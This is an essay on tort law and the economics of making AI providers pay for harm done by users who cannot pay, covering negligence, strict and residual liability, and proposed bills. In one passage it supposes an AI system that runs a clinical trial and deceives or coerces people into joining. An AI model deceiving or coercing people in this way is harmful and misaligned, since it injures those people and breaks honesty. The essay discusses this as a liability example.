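# Liability of AI model providers for harm done by users who cannot pay

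## The problem of the wrongdoer who cannot pay

When a chatbot user shoots strangers and then commits suicide, the company that supplied the chatbot may be the only defendant able to pay the wounded and the bereaved. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that victims and families of the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on similar facts.

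Whether such a company should pay is a question of tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. A *misuser* is a user who harms someone else with an AI model, deliberately or carelessly. A *provider* is a company that develops and releases a model, or runs one for others. A misuser is *judgment-proof* when he cannot pay a damages award because he is poor, dead, unidentified or beyond the court's reach.

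The main setting is the United States, where each of the fifty states has its own tort law, made mostly by judges as they decide cases. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), these bodies of law closely resemble one another, and much of what holds for them also holds in other common-law countries such as Britain and Canada.

### Why misusers so often cannot pay

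*The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles, 2006) uses simple figures to show that being judgment-proof is a matter of degree. Someone with $20,000 in assets can pay in full for $10,000 of damage, but is 80 percent judgment-proof if the damage is $100,000 and 98 percent if it is $1 million. A death or a crippling injury can easily lead to a claim near $1 million, and few individuals could pay more than a fraction of that.

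Poverty is only part of the reason victims cannot collect. State and federal laws shelter much of an ordinary person's income, home, trusts and retirement savings from creditors, and bankruptcy can wipe out many of the debts that remain. Gilles concluded that most Americans are judgment-proof because of these legal protections, not because they are poor. A plaintiff's lawyer in an injury case typically takes a third of whatever the client recovers, so a claim has to be worth at least three times the cost of pursuing it. A lawyer who expects to collect little will turn down even a strong case, so many of these wrongs never reach a court.

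Insurance covers some accidents that the wrongdoer cannot pay for. Homeowners usually carry liability insurance, and if one of them carelessly lets an AI agent wreck a neighbor's files, the insurer may pay. But insurers almost always exclude intentional harm, so someone who wrecks the files on purpose is unlikely to be covered.

Deliberate misusers are also likely to be out of reach for other reasons. If a misuser dies, the victims have a claim against an estate that may hold almost nothing, and if he goes to prison, he loses most of his earnings. Victims cannot collect from a hacker they cannot identify. A misuser who lives abroad may avoid paying even if he is identified and has the money, because an American court lacks jurisdiction over him or because the courts of his own country will not enforce its judgment.

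Figures on criminal restitution, the money a court orders an offender to pay to victims, give some idea of the scale of the problem. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that $110 billion of federal restitution was outstanding at the end of fiscal year 2016, and that federal prosecutors had written off $100 billion of it as uncollectible because the offenders could not pay. A defense lawyers' association repeated the $100 billion figure in a September 2025 report, which Lowrey (2025) covered in *Criminal Restitution Fails Defendants, Victims, Report Says*. These totals cover all federal crimes, and restitution is not the same as tort damages. Still, these offenders had been caught, convicted and ordered to pay, which puts their victims in a better position than most people injured by an anonymous misuser.

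When a wrongdoer cannot pay, victims bear the cost of their own injuries, and the threat of damages can fail to deter. Gilles took the second point from the economist Steven Shavell and illustrated it with a homeowner and an icy path. Clearing the ice costs $90 and removes a 1 percent chance that a visitor will suffer a $20,000 injury. The expected harm is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200, so a sensible owner clears the path. But an owner from whom a court could collect only $5,000 expects to lose just 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 by leaving the ice. The threat of damages gives the owner enough reason to clear it only if the collectible assets exceed $9,000, because 0.01 × $9,000 = $90. In general, a person with collectible assets *A*, facing a harm larger than *A* that has probability *p*, has a financial reason to take a precaution only if it costs less than *p* × *A*, no matter how much the harm exceeds *A*.

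This reasoning best fits careless misusers, such as someone who releases an AI agent onto the internet without checking what it can do. Deliberate criminals are even harder to deter with damages. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) observed that liability does too little to restrain people who already know they are breaking the law, and that victims will go unpaid if their only recourse is against small, hostile actors with limited funds.

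Arnold proposed holding developers liable, since they have the most control over whether powerful systems fall into the wrong hands. The need to compensate victims is not enough to justify choosing the provider, because a public fund could pay them just as well. Deterrence is a more specific reason, because the provider, unlike a public fund, can sometimes prevent the harm. How much a provider can prevent is one of the main points in dispute.

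### How a negligence claim works

Most claims against a provider will rest on *negligence*, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care toward people to whom one owes a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example. A company releases a powerful general-purpose AI system without carefully checking how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to develop a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. The owners of the ruined machines sue the company, and they have to establish four things.

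1. **Duty.** The company owed them a duty of care. People ordinarily owe one to anybody whom their conduct puts at risk of physical harm, and the duty covers property as well as persons. It extends to purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains, so people whose savings a hacker steals may be worse placed than people whose computers he destroys.
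2. **Breach.** The company took less than reasonable care. Courts consider precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and the customs of the industry. A developer that skips tests which its competitors routinely run has handed the plaintiffs good evidence.
3. **Cause.** The damage would not have happened without the breach, and it is connected closely enough to the breach for the law to count it. The example simply stipulates the factual part: the criminal could not have built or used the worm without the system, or if the safeguards had been adequate. Real plaintiffs may struggle here. Someone whose bank password a thief has stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose.
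4. **Damage.** The plaintiffs suffered a loss of a kind that tort law compensates.

Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it. A provider that persuades the judge it owed no duty can therefore end the case before a jury considers its safeguards.

### Where a claim against a supplier usually fails

Suits against people who made someone else's wrong possible tend to founder at duty or at cause.

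Traditionally, nobody has a general duty to prevent one stranger from harming another. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates this rule with a woman who knows that her former boyfriend is violently jealous and sometimes visits a certain bar. She meets a new date there anyway, and the former boyfriend turns up and beats the date. On similar facts, an Iowa court ruled for the defendant as a matter of law in *Fiala v. Rains* (1994). Courts have set similar limits on duty in ordinary commerce. For instance, car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers hold valid licenses, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly.

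The obstacle to establishing causation is the *superseding cause*, a later act, often a crime, that courts treat as ending the earlier actor's responsibility. Judges once held only the final wrongdoer in the chain liable. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of a train engineer who neglects to sound his horn at a crossing, where a careless motorist then pushes a stopped car onto the track. Under the old approach, only the motorist was liable, even if the horn would have saved the person in the stopped car.

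The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out the modern approach. It is a summary of American tort law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes for courts to draw on. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of somebody else. Under section 34, when an independent act intervenes, the earlier actor is still liable for harms that result from the risks that made his conduct careless. So a crime does not relieve the earlier actor of liability if the danger of that very crime was the reason for taking care. The engineer in the example shares liability with the motorist, and a jury divides the damages between them.

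A careless party's liability is limited to the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. Suppose that a badly made car stalls on railway tracks and a train engineer with plenty of time to stop runs it down out of malice. The manufacturer is not liable for the death, because the risk of a murderous engineer is not what makes it careless to build a car that stalls. In the case of the worm, by contrast, if releasing the system without safeguards was careless, it was largely because criminals might use it to write things like worms. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that AI companies have themselves warned of serious misuse, which makes it hard for them to call such misuse unforeseeable afterward.

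Goldberg and Zipursky think that the *Restatement* does not describe the law that courts apply. They accept that courts sometimes make a remote wrongdoer pay, but only on limited grounds, and they object to treating every careless act that enables a crime as ordinary negligence. Their complaint centers on Section 37, which reserves the traditional no-duty rule for people whose conduct did nothing to create the risk, and so would seldom protect a company that sells a dangerous product. Their strongest example is a manufacturer that knows terrorists can turn its fertilizer into a bomb. They argue that, under the *Restatement*, it would be liable to the victims if it unreasonably failed to reduce that risk. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of such a suit, brought by the owner of bombed buildings, on grounds of both duty and cause.

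Like an AI model, fertilizer has many lawful uses and a few terrible ones, and its maker knows about both. The decision is therefore bad for plaintiffs, but it is not conclusive, since a provider may be able to monitor its customers and change its product after release in ways that a fertilizer company cannot. State courts also disagree about the *Restatement*. Iowa's Supreme Court has adopted its tests of duty and causation, while courts in some other states have rejected its approach to duty. Even in Iowa, a plaintiff would have to contend with one opinion in a tavern case before the state's Supreme Court (2013), which cited the drafters' caution that crime is much less likely than carelessness, so a defendant has less reason to guard against it.

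### Other routes to the supplier

Under *strict liability*, people must pay for harm they cause whether or not they took care. American courts impose it on people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas, among others. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivable that courts would treat advanced AI development as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability. But they note that judges are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities and typically decline to apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object is no longer in their possession.

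*Secondary liability* is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed directly, as when one person knowingly helps another commit fraud. A negligence claim against a provider is formally different, because the plaintiff accuses the provider of its own wrong. But the same facts can support both kinds of claim, and either may leave the provider paying for an injury that the misuser inflicted. How much it pays depends partly on whether the state applies joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant.

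### Closed and open-weight release

How a provider releases a model strongly affects what it can do about misuse. In a *closed release*, the model runs on the provider's servers, and users can only send it requests, either through a website such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface that connects it to other software. The provider can look for suspicious requests, require proof of age or profession before unlocking certain abilities, and cut off a user's access. Ramakrishnan calls these protections "decidedly imperfect" but still substantial.

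In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, so that anyone can run and alter the model. A user with modest technical skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer does not see how people use or alter the model, and it cannot recall copies they have already downloaded. But open release also lets outside researchers inspect the model's internal workings, which they generally cannot do through a programming interface, and it may leave power over the technology less concentrated in a few companies. Some developers give the weights to trusted researchers and offer the public only hosted access.

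The developer and the host may be different companies, since anyone can set up a service that runs another firm's published model. A victim may then face a misuser who cannot pay, a host that knew the misuser as a customer, and a developer that did not know the misuser existed.

Views on who should pay fall into three broad groups. Some people think the provider should pay whatever the misuser cannot, however careful the provider was. Others think it should pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A third group thinks misuse is the user's responsibility alone, and that a provider should pay only if it intended the harm.

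## The view that the supplier should pay whatever the user cannot

The economic case for making the supplier pay begins with people who have less to lose than the harm they might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how such people behave under different liability rules and found that they take too little care and do too much of whatever creates the risk. For example, an electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

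People who cannot pay for the harm they do also have little reason to insure themselves. If a man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of liability coverage, seven-tenths of his premium would go toward the $70,000 he could never have been made to pay, so he may sensibly decide to go without.

Negligence gives people with few assets a somewhat stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. A person who takes due care owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Suppose that clearing the icy path still costs $90 and cuts the chance of an injury from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, the owner needs $9,000 in assets, as before, to have a financial reason to clear it. Under negligence, $4,500 is enough, because clearing the path removes the whole 2 percent chance of having to pay, and 0.02 × $4,500 = $90. But anyone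 poor enough will ignore both rules, and so will a misuser who does not expect to survive his crime.

### Hay and Spier's model

If the threat of damages cannot reach the user, it may still reach the company that supplied him. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, built a model of products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers, which people buy for themselves and sometimes use to hurt strangers. It has these parts:

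- *x* is what the maker spends on the safety of each unit. Hay and Spier set its other production costs to zero.
- *y* is what the user's own care costs him, in money or trouble.
- π(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a unit injures a stranger. It falls as either *x* or *y* rises.
- *d* is the victim's damages, and *w* is the user's wealth.

Many makers compete, so the price just covers their costs. Makers can always pay what they owe.

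If a user can pay in full, so that *w* is at least as large as *d*, he should bear the liability alone, according to Hay and Spier's Proposition 1. Since he pays for any injury, he chooses the care that minimizes *y* + π*d*, which is also the sum society would want minimized. He will pay extra for a mower with a guard whenever the guard saves him more in expected damages than it costs, so competing makers will supply one. Each unit costs him *x* + *y* + π*d*, the full social cost, so he buys only as many as are worth that cost. Shifting some of the damages to the maker would improve nothing and would weaken the user's reason to be careful.

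Suppose that all users are alike and none can pay in full. If users alone are liable, each treats an injury as costing *w*, the most he can pay, instead of *d*, the full harm, and so takes too little care. He will not pay for safety features that mostly protect strangers, so makers leave them out. He also buys too much, because the price and his expected liability together are less than the full cost of his use, including the harm to others.

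*Residual liability* is Hay and Spier's remedy. The user pays min(*d*, *w*), meaning the damages or everything he has, whichever is less, and the maker pays the rest. Their Proposition 2 is that this is the best of all strict liability rules when users are alike and poor. Competition now pushes the price to *x* + π(*d* − *w*), because makers have to cover the damages they expect to pay. Adding the user's care and his own expected damages gives

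*x* + π(*d* − *w*) + *y* + π*w* = *x* + *y* + π*d*,

which is the full social cost again. If damages are $100,000, the user has $30,000, and one unit in 10,000 causes an injury, the maker adds $7 to the price and the user expects to lose $3. Together they bear the whole $10 of expected harm.

Price and quantity are therefore efficient. Design is too, because customers choose the maker with the lowest total cost, which includes all expected harm. The user still takes too little care, because he can lose only his wealth, *w*. He would take even less if the maker were liable for all the harm, which is why the user has to pay first.

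A tax of $10 a unit would also get the quantity right, but a maker that paid the same tax however safe its design was would have no reason to improve safety. Requiring users to carry insurance has the same weakness. Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such a requirement may also keep people with few assets out of an activity. Few people would buy a liability policy to open a chatbot account.

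Hay and Spier meant the model to cover deliberate harm as well as accidents, since even a criminal can avoid injuring people unnecessarily or look harder for honest work. They left open whether the criminal's gain should count as a benefit to society.

### Why reasonable care may not be enough

Proposition 2 compares strict liability rules only with one another, so it does not show that a careful maker should pay. That part of the argument comes from a later paper. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) gave two reasons to prefer strict liability to negligence when an activity remains dangerous despite ordinary care.

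One reason is that courts cannot check every precaution a firm should take. A firm that blasts rock with explosives has to train its workers, assess the rock, choose the charges and decide where to put them. A court will catch some failures and miss others, and under negligence the firm has little financial reason to prevent the failures that courts will miss. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm that any of them causes. An AI provider also makes many choices that outsiders would struggle to reconstruct, such as how many people review suspicious accounts and how hard testers try to get around the safeguards.

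Shavell's other reason concerns how much of a dangerous activity people do. Suppose a car trip, driven carefully, costs the driver $50 and still imposes $70 of expected harm on others. The trip is worth making only if he values it at more than $120. A careful driver owes nothing under negligence, so he goes whenever he values the trip at more than $50. Likewise, a provider that has taken every precaution a court would require has no financial reason to count the remaining harm when it decides whether to release a model.

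In ordinary accidents, negligence has the compensating advantage that potential victims take more care when they expect to bear their own losses. This advantage matters little when someone misuses an AI model to attack strangers. Shavell noted that people living near a railway can do little about the risk of a chemical spill, and the strangers attacked by a misuser can usually do even less to protect themselves.

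### When users differ

Hay and Spier's rule can fail badly when users differ. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Of every hundred potential buyers, ninety-nine are harmless and value it at $12.99. The hundredth values it at $310.01, will cause $300 of harm with it, and has nothing to pay the victim with.

If users alone are liable, the price is $10 and all hundred buy. Each harmless buyer gains $2.99. The harmful buyer's purchase adds a net gain of $0.01, because he values the product at $310.01, while producing it costs $10 and the harm is $300. The total gain is 99 × $2.99 + $0.01 = $296.02.

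Under residual liability, makers expect to pay $300 for every hundred units, or $3 each, so the price rises to $13. That is one cent more than the product is worth to the ninety-nine harmless buyers, so they all stop buying. Makers then expect to pay $300 on every unit they sell, and the price rises to $310. The harmful buyer still buys, since he values the product at $310.01. The makers compensate the victim, but the harm still happens, and the total gain falls from $296.02 to one cent because ninety-nine people no longer get a product they wanted.

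The example counts the harmful buyer's $310.01 as a benefit, which is hard to accept if he is a murderer. Residual liability still does worse if we leave it out, because he buys the product and does the harm under either rule. But if he valued the product at only $200, residual liability would close the market, since nobody would pay $310. Closing the market loses $186.01 for every hundred buyers if his $200 counts as a benefit. It gains $13.99 if his $200 doesn't count, because the $300 injury and the $10 cost of his unit exceed what the harmless buyers would have gained. So an argument that residual liability drives useful products off the market depends partly on how much weight a criminal's satisfaction deserves.

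The result in the example depends on which buyers leave when the price rises. Residual liability raises the price by the average harm per buyer, but the efficient single price reflects the harm done by the buyers whom a small price change would bring in or drive out. If harmful buyers are more sensitive to price than harmless ones, residual liability beats liability for users alone, even though the price ends up somewhat too low. If harmless buyers are more sensitive, residual liability may do better or worse, and liability for users alone becomes more attractive as the gap in harmfulness between the two groups grows. Some misusers of AI are probably sensitive to price and others are not. A few dollars a month will not deter someone planning a massacre, but a spammer who sends millions of messages for a tiny return on each may watch the cost closely.

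A different distortion arises when buyers differ in wealth and the maker cannot tell who is solvent. Solvent buyers will pay for any harm themselves, so the maker need not charge them for it. Insolvent buyers have to pay in advance through a higher price, but they can pretend to be solvent and take the lower one. Hay and Spier showed that competing makers therefore sell two versions. Insolvent buyers get a sensibly safe product with the expected damages added to its price. Solvent buyers get a product with enough extra spent on safety to raise its price to the same level, so insolvent buyers have no reason to switch. If a sensibly safe product costs $10 to make and carries $3 of expected damages, solvent buyers get one that costs $13 to make, and the extra $3 buys less than $3 worth of safety. Hay and Spier concluded that residual liability is worth this waste only if the share of insolvent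 users is large enough.

Both results assume perfect competition, which poorly describes a field where a handful of companies build the most capable models. Friehe, Rössler and Schulte (2023), in *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers*, replaced the competing makers with a monopolist. Residual liability did better than liability for users alone if the monopolist could tell its customers apart. It did at least as well if customers differed only in their wealth, whether or not the monopolist could tell them apart.

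The case became harder when customers differed in how much harm they would do and the monopolist could not tell them apart. A customer with $30,000 has the same $30,000 at stake whether he might cause $100,000 of harm or $10 million. Such customers all make the same choices, so the monopolist cannot use different prices and versions to separate the more dangerous from the less dangerous. It must serve all of them or none, and under residual liability it may turn them all away, even where society would be better off if it served them. However, Friehe and colleagues found that the advantages of residual liability grow with the number of users who cannot pay.

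### How well the models describe AI

Unlike the maker of a lawnmower, the host of an AI model can watch people use it. Hay and Spier assumed that a maker can neither observe nor control what buyers do after the sale, and they contrasted makers with employers, who can supervise their workers and dismiss the bad ones. A closed-release provider falls between the two. In the $10 example, a provider that could pick out the one harmful buyer would charge him $310 or close his account, and the other ninety-nine would keep buying at $10. In principle, monitoring therefore removes much of the distortion, but a provider sees what people type, which may reveal little about their plans and almost nothing about their wealth.

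Residual liability would also give the provider a strong reason to look harder for misuse, since it would pay for the harm done by misusers it missed. That is the purpose of the rule, but the extra monitoring would also reduce the privacy of harmless users, which the models leave out.

The liability models apply least well to freely released weights. Residual liability works by raising the price of a risky product, but a developer that gives its weights away charges no price. It would have to cover the damages from other income or keep the model to itself. The developer's spending on safety, *x*, also has less effect on the probability of harm when users can strip out the safeguards. The developer would then control the risk mainly by deciding whether to publish the weights, and residual liability would strongly influence that decision.

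Hay and Spier's basic model assumes that spending on safety does not make the product less useful to buyers, though they thought they could relax this assumption. For a general-purpose AI model, safety and usefulness conflict constantly, because identically worded requests may help a burglar or a locksmith. Hay and Spier also ignored litigation costs. They thought maker liability would be worthwhile only if the unpaid share of damages was large enough to justify those costs, and killings by misusers with no money easily meet that condition.

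Finally, both models have a single supplier. Hay and Spier ended with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which Timothy McVeigh combined fertilizer with diesel fuel from a Conoco station in a rented Ryder truck and killed 168 people. They asked whether the fertilizer maker, Conoco and Ryder should all pay, and left the answer to others. A shooter who used a chatbot also had a gun, and different companies may have developed and hosted the chatbot. A rule that the supplier pays the rest does not settle which supplier should pay, or how to divide the payment among several.

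### Proposals for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest argument for strict liability in AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that the law should make developers bear the risks they now impose on outsiders. Negligence would require only well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would have a reason to look for better methods.

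Some harms would be too large for even the richest developer to pay for, leaving it in the same position as Shavell's electric company. Weil would therefore impose punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the plaintiff's loss, after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. He imagined an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, which, divided among the hundred participants, would give each another $20 million. Weil's longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), discussed sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

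These awards would be two hundred times the actual loss. Weil acknowledged that courts dislike high multiples and usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove, but he thought state courts or legislatures could change those rules. It would also be hard to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, though he pointed out that regulators face the same problem earlier and with less information. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that they pay for risk before anything goes wrong.

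In the clinical trial, the system does something that nobody asked it to do. Weil is much more cautious about liability when a user misuses the system. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz described products that let a caller imitate a celebrity's voice. He argued that the companies selling them should bear some responsibility because scammers are often abroad or penniless, which is the judgment-proof problem. Weil answered that such a company should certainly pay if a reasonable precaution would have stopped the scam. He would support strict liability only if the technology's risks to outsiders exceeded the benefits they got from it that the company was not paid for. Dangerous uses of a general tool are often hard to separate from good ones, and he worried that strict liability would suppress both.

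Labenz also asked about a user who talks to a chatbot about going on a rampage and gets an ambiguous or encouraging reply. Weil doubted that the company should be strictly liable for the deaths, since its system had only talked to the killer, but he thought the company might be liable for having no way to report the threat. So Weil, the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI, would not apply it to the most obvious cases in which the misuser is dead or penniless.

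The bill that Weil backed would not cover those cases either. *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly by Representative Lauren Carson and two colleagues, would make developers of very large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the models. It would apply only if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it, and only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended that conduct or could have anticipated it. A developer could avoid liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

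According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), a press release that quotes Weil in support, the bill would deliberately exempt developers from liability for harm that a user caused intentionally or negligently, because such a user is already liable under existing law. That is true, but it does not help a victim whose attacker is dead or has no money. The bill would make developers liable when nobody is legally at fault, but not when the person at fault cannot pay.

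Two other proposals do cover deliberate misuse, but only for the worst harms. In his statement to the Senate, Arnold recommended strict liability for developers, and for some companies that deploy their models, when the harm comes from an attack on critical infrastructure or from a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. He compared this with the strict liability Congress already imposes for releasing hazardous chemicals. He also suggested that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly published model weights. He warned that if the rule covered only theft, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights itself. To protect open development, he would consider limiting liability to the largest developers or letting others apply for an exemption.

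The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that it hopes legislatures will adopt. It would make a developer strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", defined as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

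The harm can come from one event or accumulate over any twelve months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used, if they are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. It applies only to companies that train or control such models. Users, universities, ordinary software companies and businesses that deploy somebody else's model are exempt, and a developer could not use its contracts to shift the cost to them. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Developers that publish a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

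Under the bill, the developer would owe the full amount from the start, whereas Hay and Spier would have it pay only what the user could not. Victims could still sue the user under existing law. The difference has no practical effect when the user is a terrorist with no assets, but it matters more when the user is a careless company that could pay for at least some of the damage, because the company would have less reason to be careful if victims went straight to the developer.

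The high thresholds also mean that the bill would not help most victims. A person shot by a chatbot user could not sue under it unless deaths connected with the model reached a hundred in a year or the harm met one of the other tests.

### Costs the provider bears and benefits it does not keep

Ramakrishnan makes the main objection to a general rule of strict liability for misuse. The rule would charge a provider for all the harm its model does, while much of the good goes to people who never pay the provider. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a complete novice learns enough to break into somebody's crypto wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to order that. He also expects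 the range of possible misuse to be so wide that insurers would struggle to cover it.

In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge held that a dangerous machine whose earnings will not cover the damage it does "ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan replied that companies do not only choose between selling a product and withdrawing it. They also make many smaller decisions about what a model will do. A developer that had to pay whenever somebody used dosage information to harm himself would train its model to refuse ordinary questions about medicine. Ramakrishnan also doubts that the market reliably keeps the products worth having, and he gives vaccines as a likely example of valuable products that the risk of lawsuits has driven out or made scarcer.

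The strength of the objection depends on who gets the benefit. If a feature is worth $10 to a subscriber and adds $3 of expected harm, the provider can add $3 to the subscription and keep offering it. The objection is therefore weak when the paying user gets the benefit, unless charging everyone the same price drives away people who value the feature less. It is stronger when the benefit goes to others, such as patients of a doctor who learned something from the model or people who use free software written with it. Open weights are the extreme case, because the developer may collect nothing from anyone. Weil conceded in the interview that strict liability has problems in that case.

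Shavell and Weil both reply that the law should keep strict liability and pay for the benefits separately. Suppose a blasting job does $5,000 of harm to outsiders and brings them $1,000 of benefits. The firm should bear a net cost of $4,000. Strict liability alone charges it $5,000, which makes blasting too expensive, while negligence charges a careful firm nothing, which makes it too cheap. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy leaves the firm with the correct net cost of $4,000. Weil noted that Congress already spends billions of dollars on grants, tax credits and other support for AI, and he thinks this support can be aimed at useful work more accurately than a general license to impose risks on strangers.

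Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate the right subsidy for something with so many unpredictable uses. His stronger point is that an overall subsidy would not change the decisions that worry him. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could also help an attacker. If the developer will have to pay for any attack, it gains by refusing, and it receives the same subsidy either way. Only a subsidy tied to providing that kind of code in those circumstances would change its decision, and no legislature is likely to write one. The government could instead reimburse developers for damages, but then taxpayers would be compensating the victims, and Ramakrishnan sees no sense in making people prove a tort claim against a developer first.

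The subsidy reply therefore works in theory but is of little help to a court, which must choose a liability rule and cannot grant subsidies. Shavell allowed that without a subsidy, large harms to outsiders favor strict liability and large benefits to them favor negligence. Help with making a pathogen could do enormous harm, and refusing it withholds little from most people, though it may hinder some legitimate research. Help with writing code or sending email has benefits spread across the whole economy. Arnold's proposal and the Future of Life Institute's bill, which confine strict liability to the gravest harms, are therefore easier to defend than a general rule that the provider pays whatever the misuser cannot. Ramakrishnan points out that a rule confined to the most dangerous capabilities would still leave the great majority of misuse to negligence law.

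## The view that the provider should pay only when it was careless

Negligence law already applies to AI companies, and Ramakrishnan thinks it should remain the main basis of their liability. On this view, a provider that took reasonable care owes nothing for a crime a user commits with its model, even if the victim gets no compensation.

### Why negligence suits general-purpose models

Negligence differs from strict liability in how it treats the coding tutor whose pupil becomes a thief and the mass-mailing tool that spreads malware, because the developer is liable only if it was careless. In the tutor's case, a jury would consider whether releasing it was reasonable, given how much it helps honest pupils. Usually it would be, but the answer might change if the developer could have noticed, at little expense, that a pupil was asking how to empty other people's wallets.

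The same reasoning applies to organizations that adapt a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that licenses a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. As a result, a patient is misdiagnosed. The university may be liable, but he would not hold the original developer liable unless it had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

He also doubts that courts could confine strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. One model can attack critical infrastructure by itself, another can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third can find them only in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, which a negligence court would weigh anyway. Arnold's proposal and the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill avoid much of this difficulty because they base liability on the harm done, which is easier to identify than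 a capability.

Shavell's objection that negligence ignores how much of a risky activity people do is harder to answer. Weil applies it to AI, arguing that if nobody knows how to prevent a failure, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This answers Weil for the most harmful models. But it is reasonable to release a model that does far more good than harm, and a careful developer would still owe nothing for the harm that model causes.

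### What counts as reasonable care

Judges and economists often describe reasonable care as a comparison of costs. The formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

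*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a provider could add a filter that blocks requests for help with computer attacks. The filter costs $1 million a year to run and turns away legitimate security work worth another $1 million, so the burden of the precaution, *B*, is $2 million. It cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, which prevents $3 million of expected harm (0.006 × $500 million). Reasonable care requires the filter because $2 million is less than $3 million. If the filter turned away $3 million of legitimate work, *B* would be $4 million and the provider could leave it out. A court applying negligence therefore counts benefits to other people, which strict liability leaves out of the provider's calculation.

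A stricter filter might cost another $2 million and cut the chance of an attack from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. That would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, so a careful provider could decline to add it and would owe nothing even if an attack occurred that the filter would have stopped.

Jurors seldom do this calculation. California's standard instruction asks them how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explained that following industry practice is not always enough, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. But courts would not expect a developer to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. Choi thought AI might be better suited to the standard for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. That would give new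 methods room to develop, but it would also let a few leading companies largely set the standard by which courts judge them.

As with the icy path, negligence can give a developer a stronger reason than strict liability to take care when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion catastrophe. Spending a total of $10 million on safety lowers the chance of the catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, $50 million lowers it to 0.5 percent, and $200 million lowers it to 0.1 percent. By Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the full $200 million, because the last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm (0.4 percent of $200 billion).

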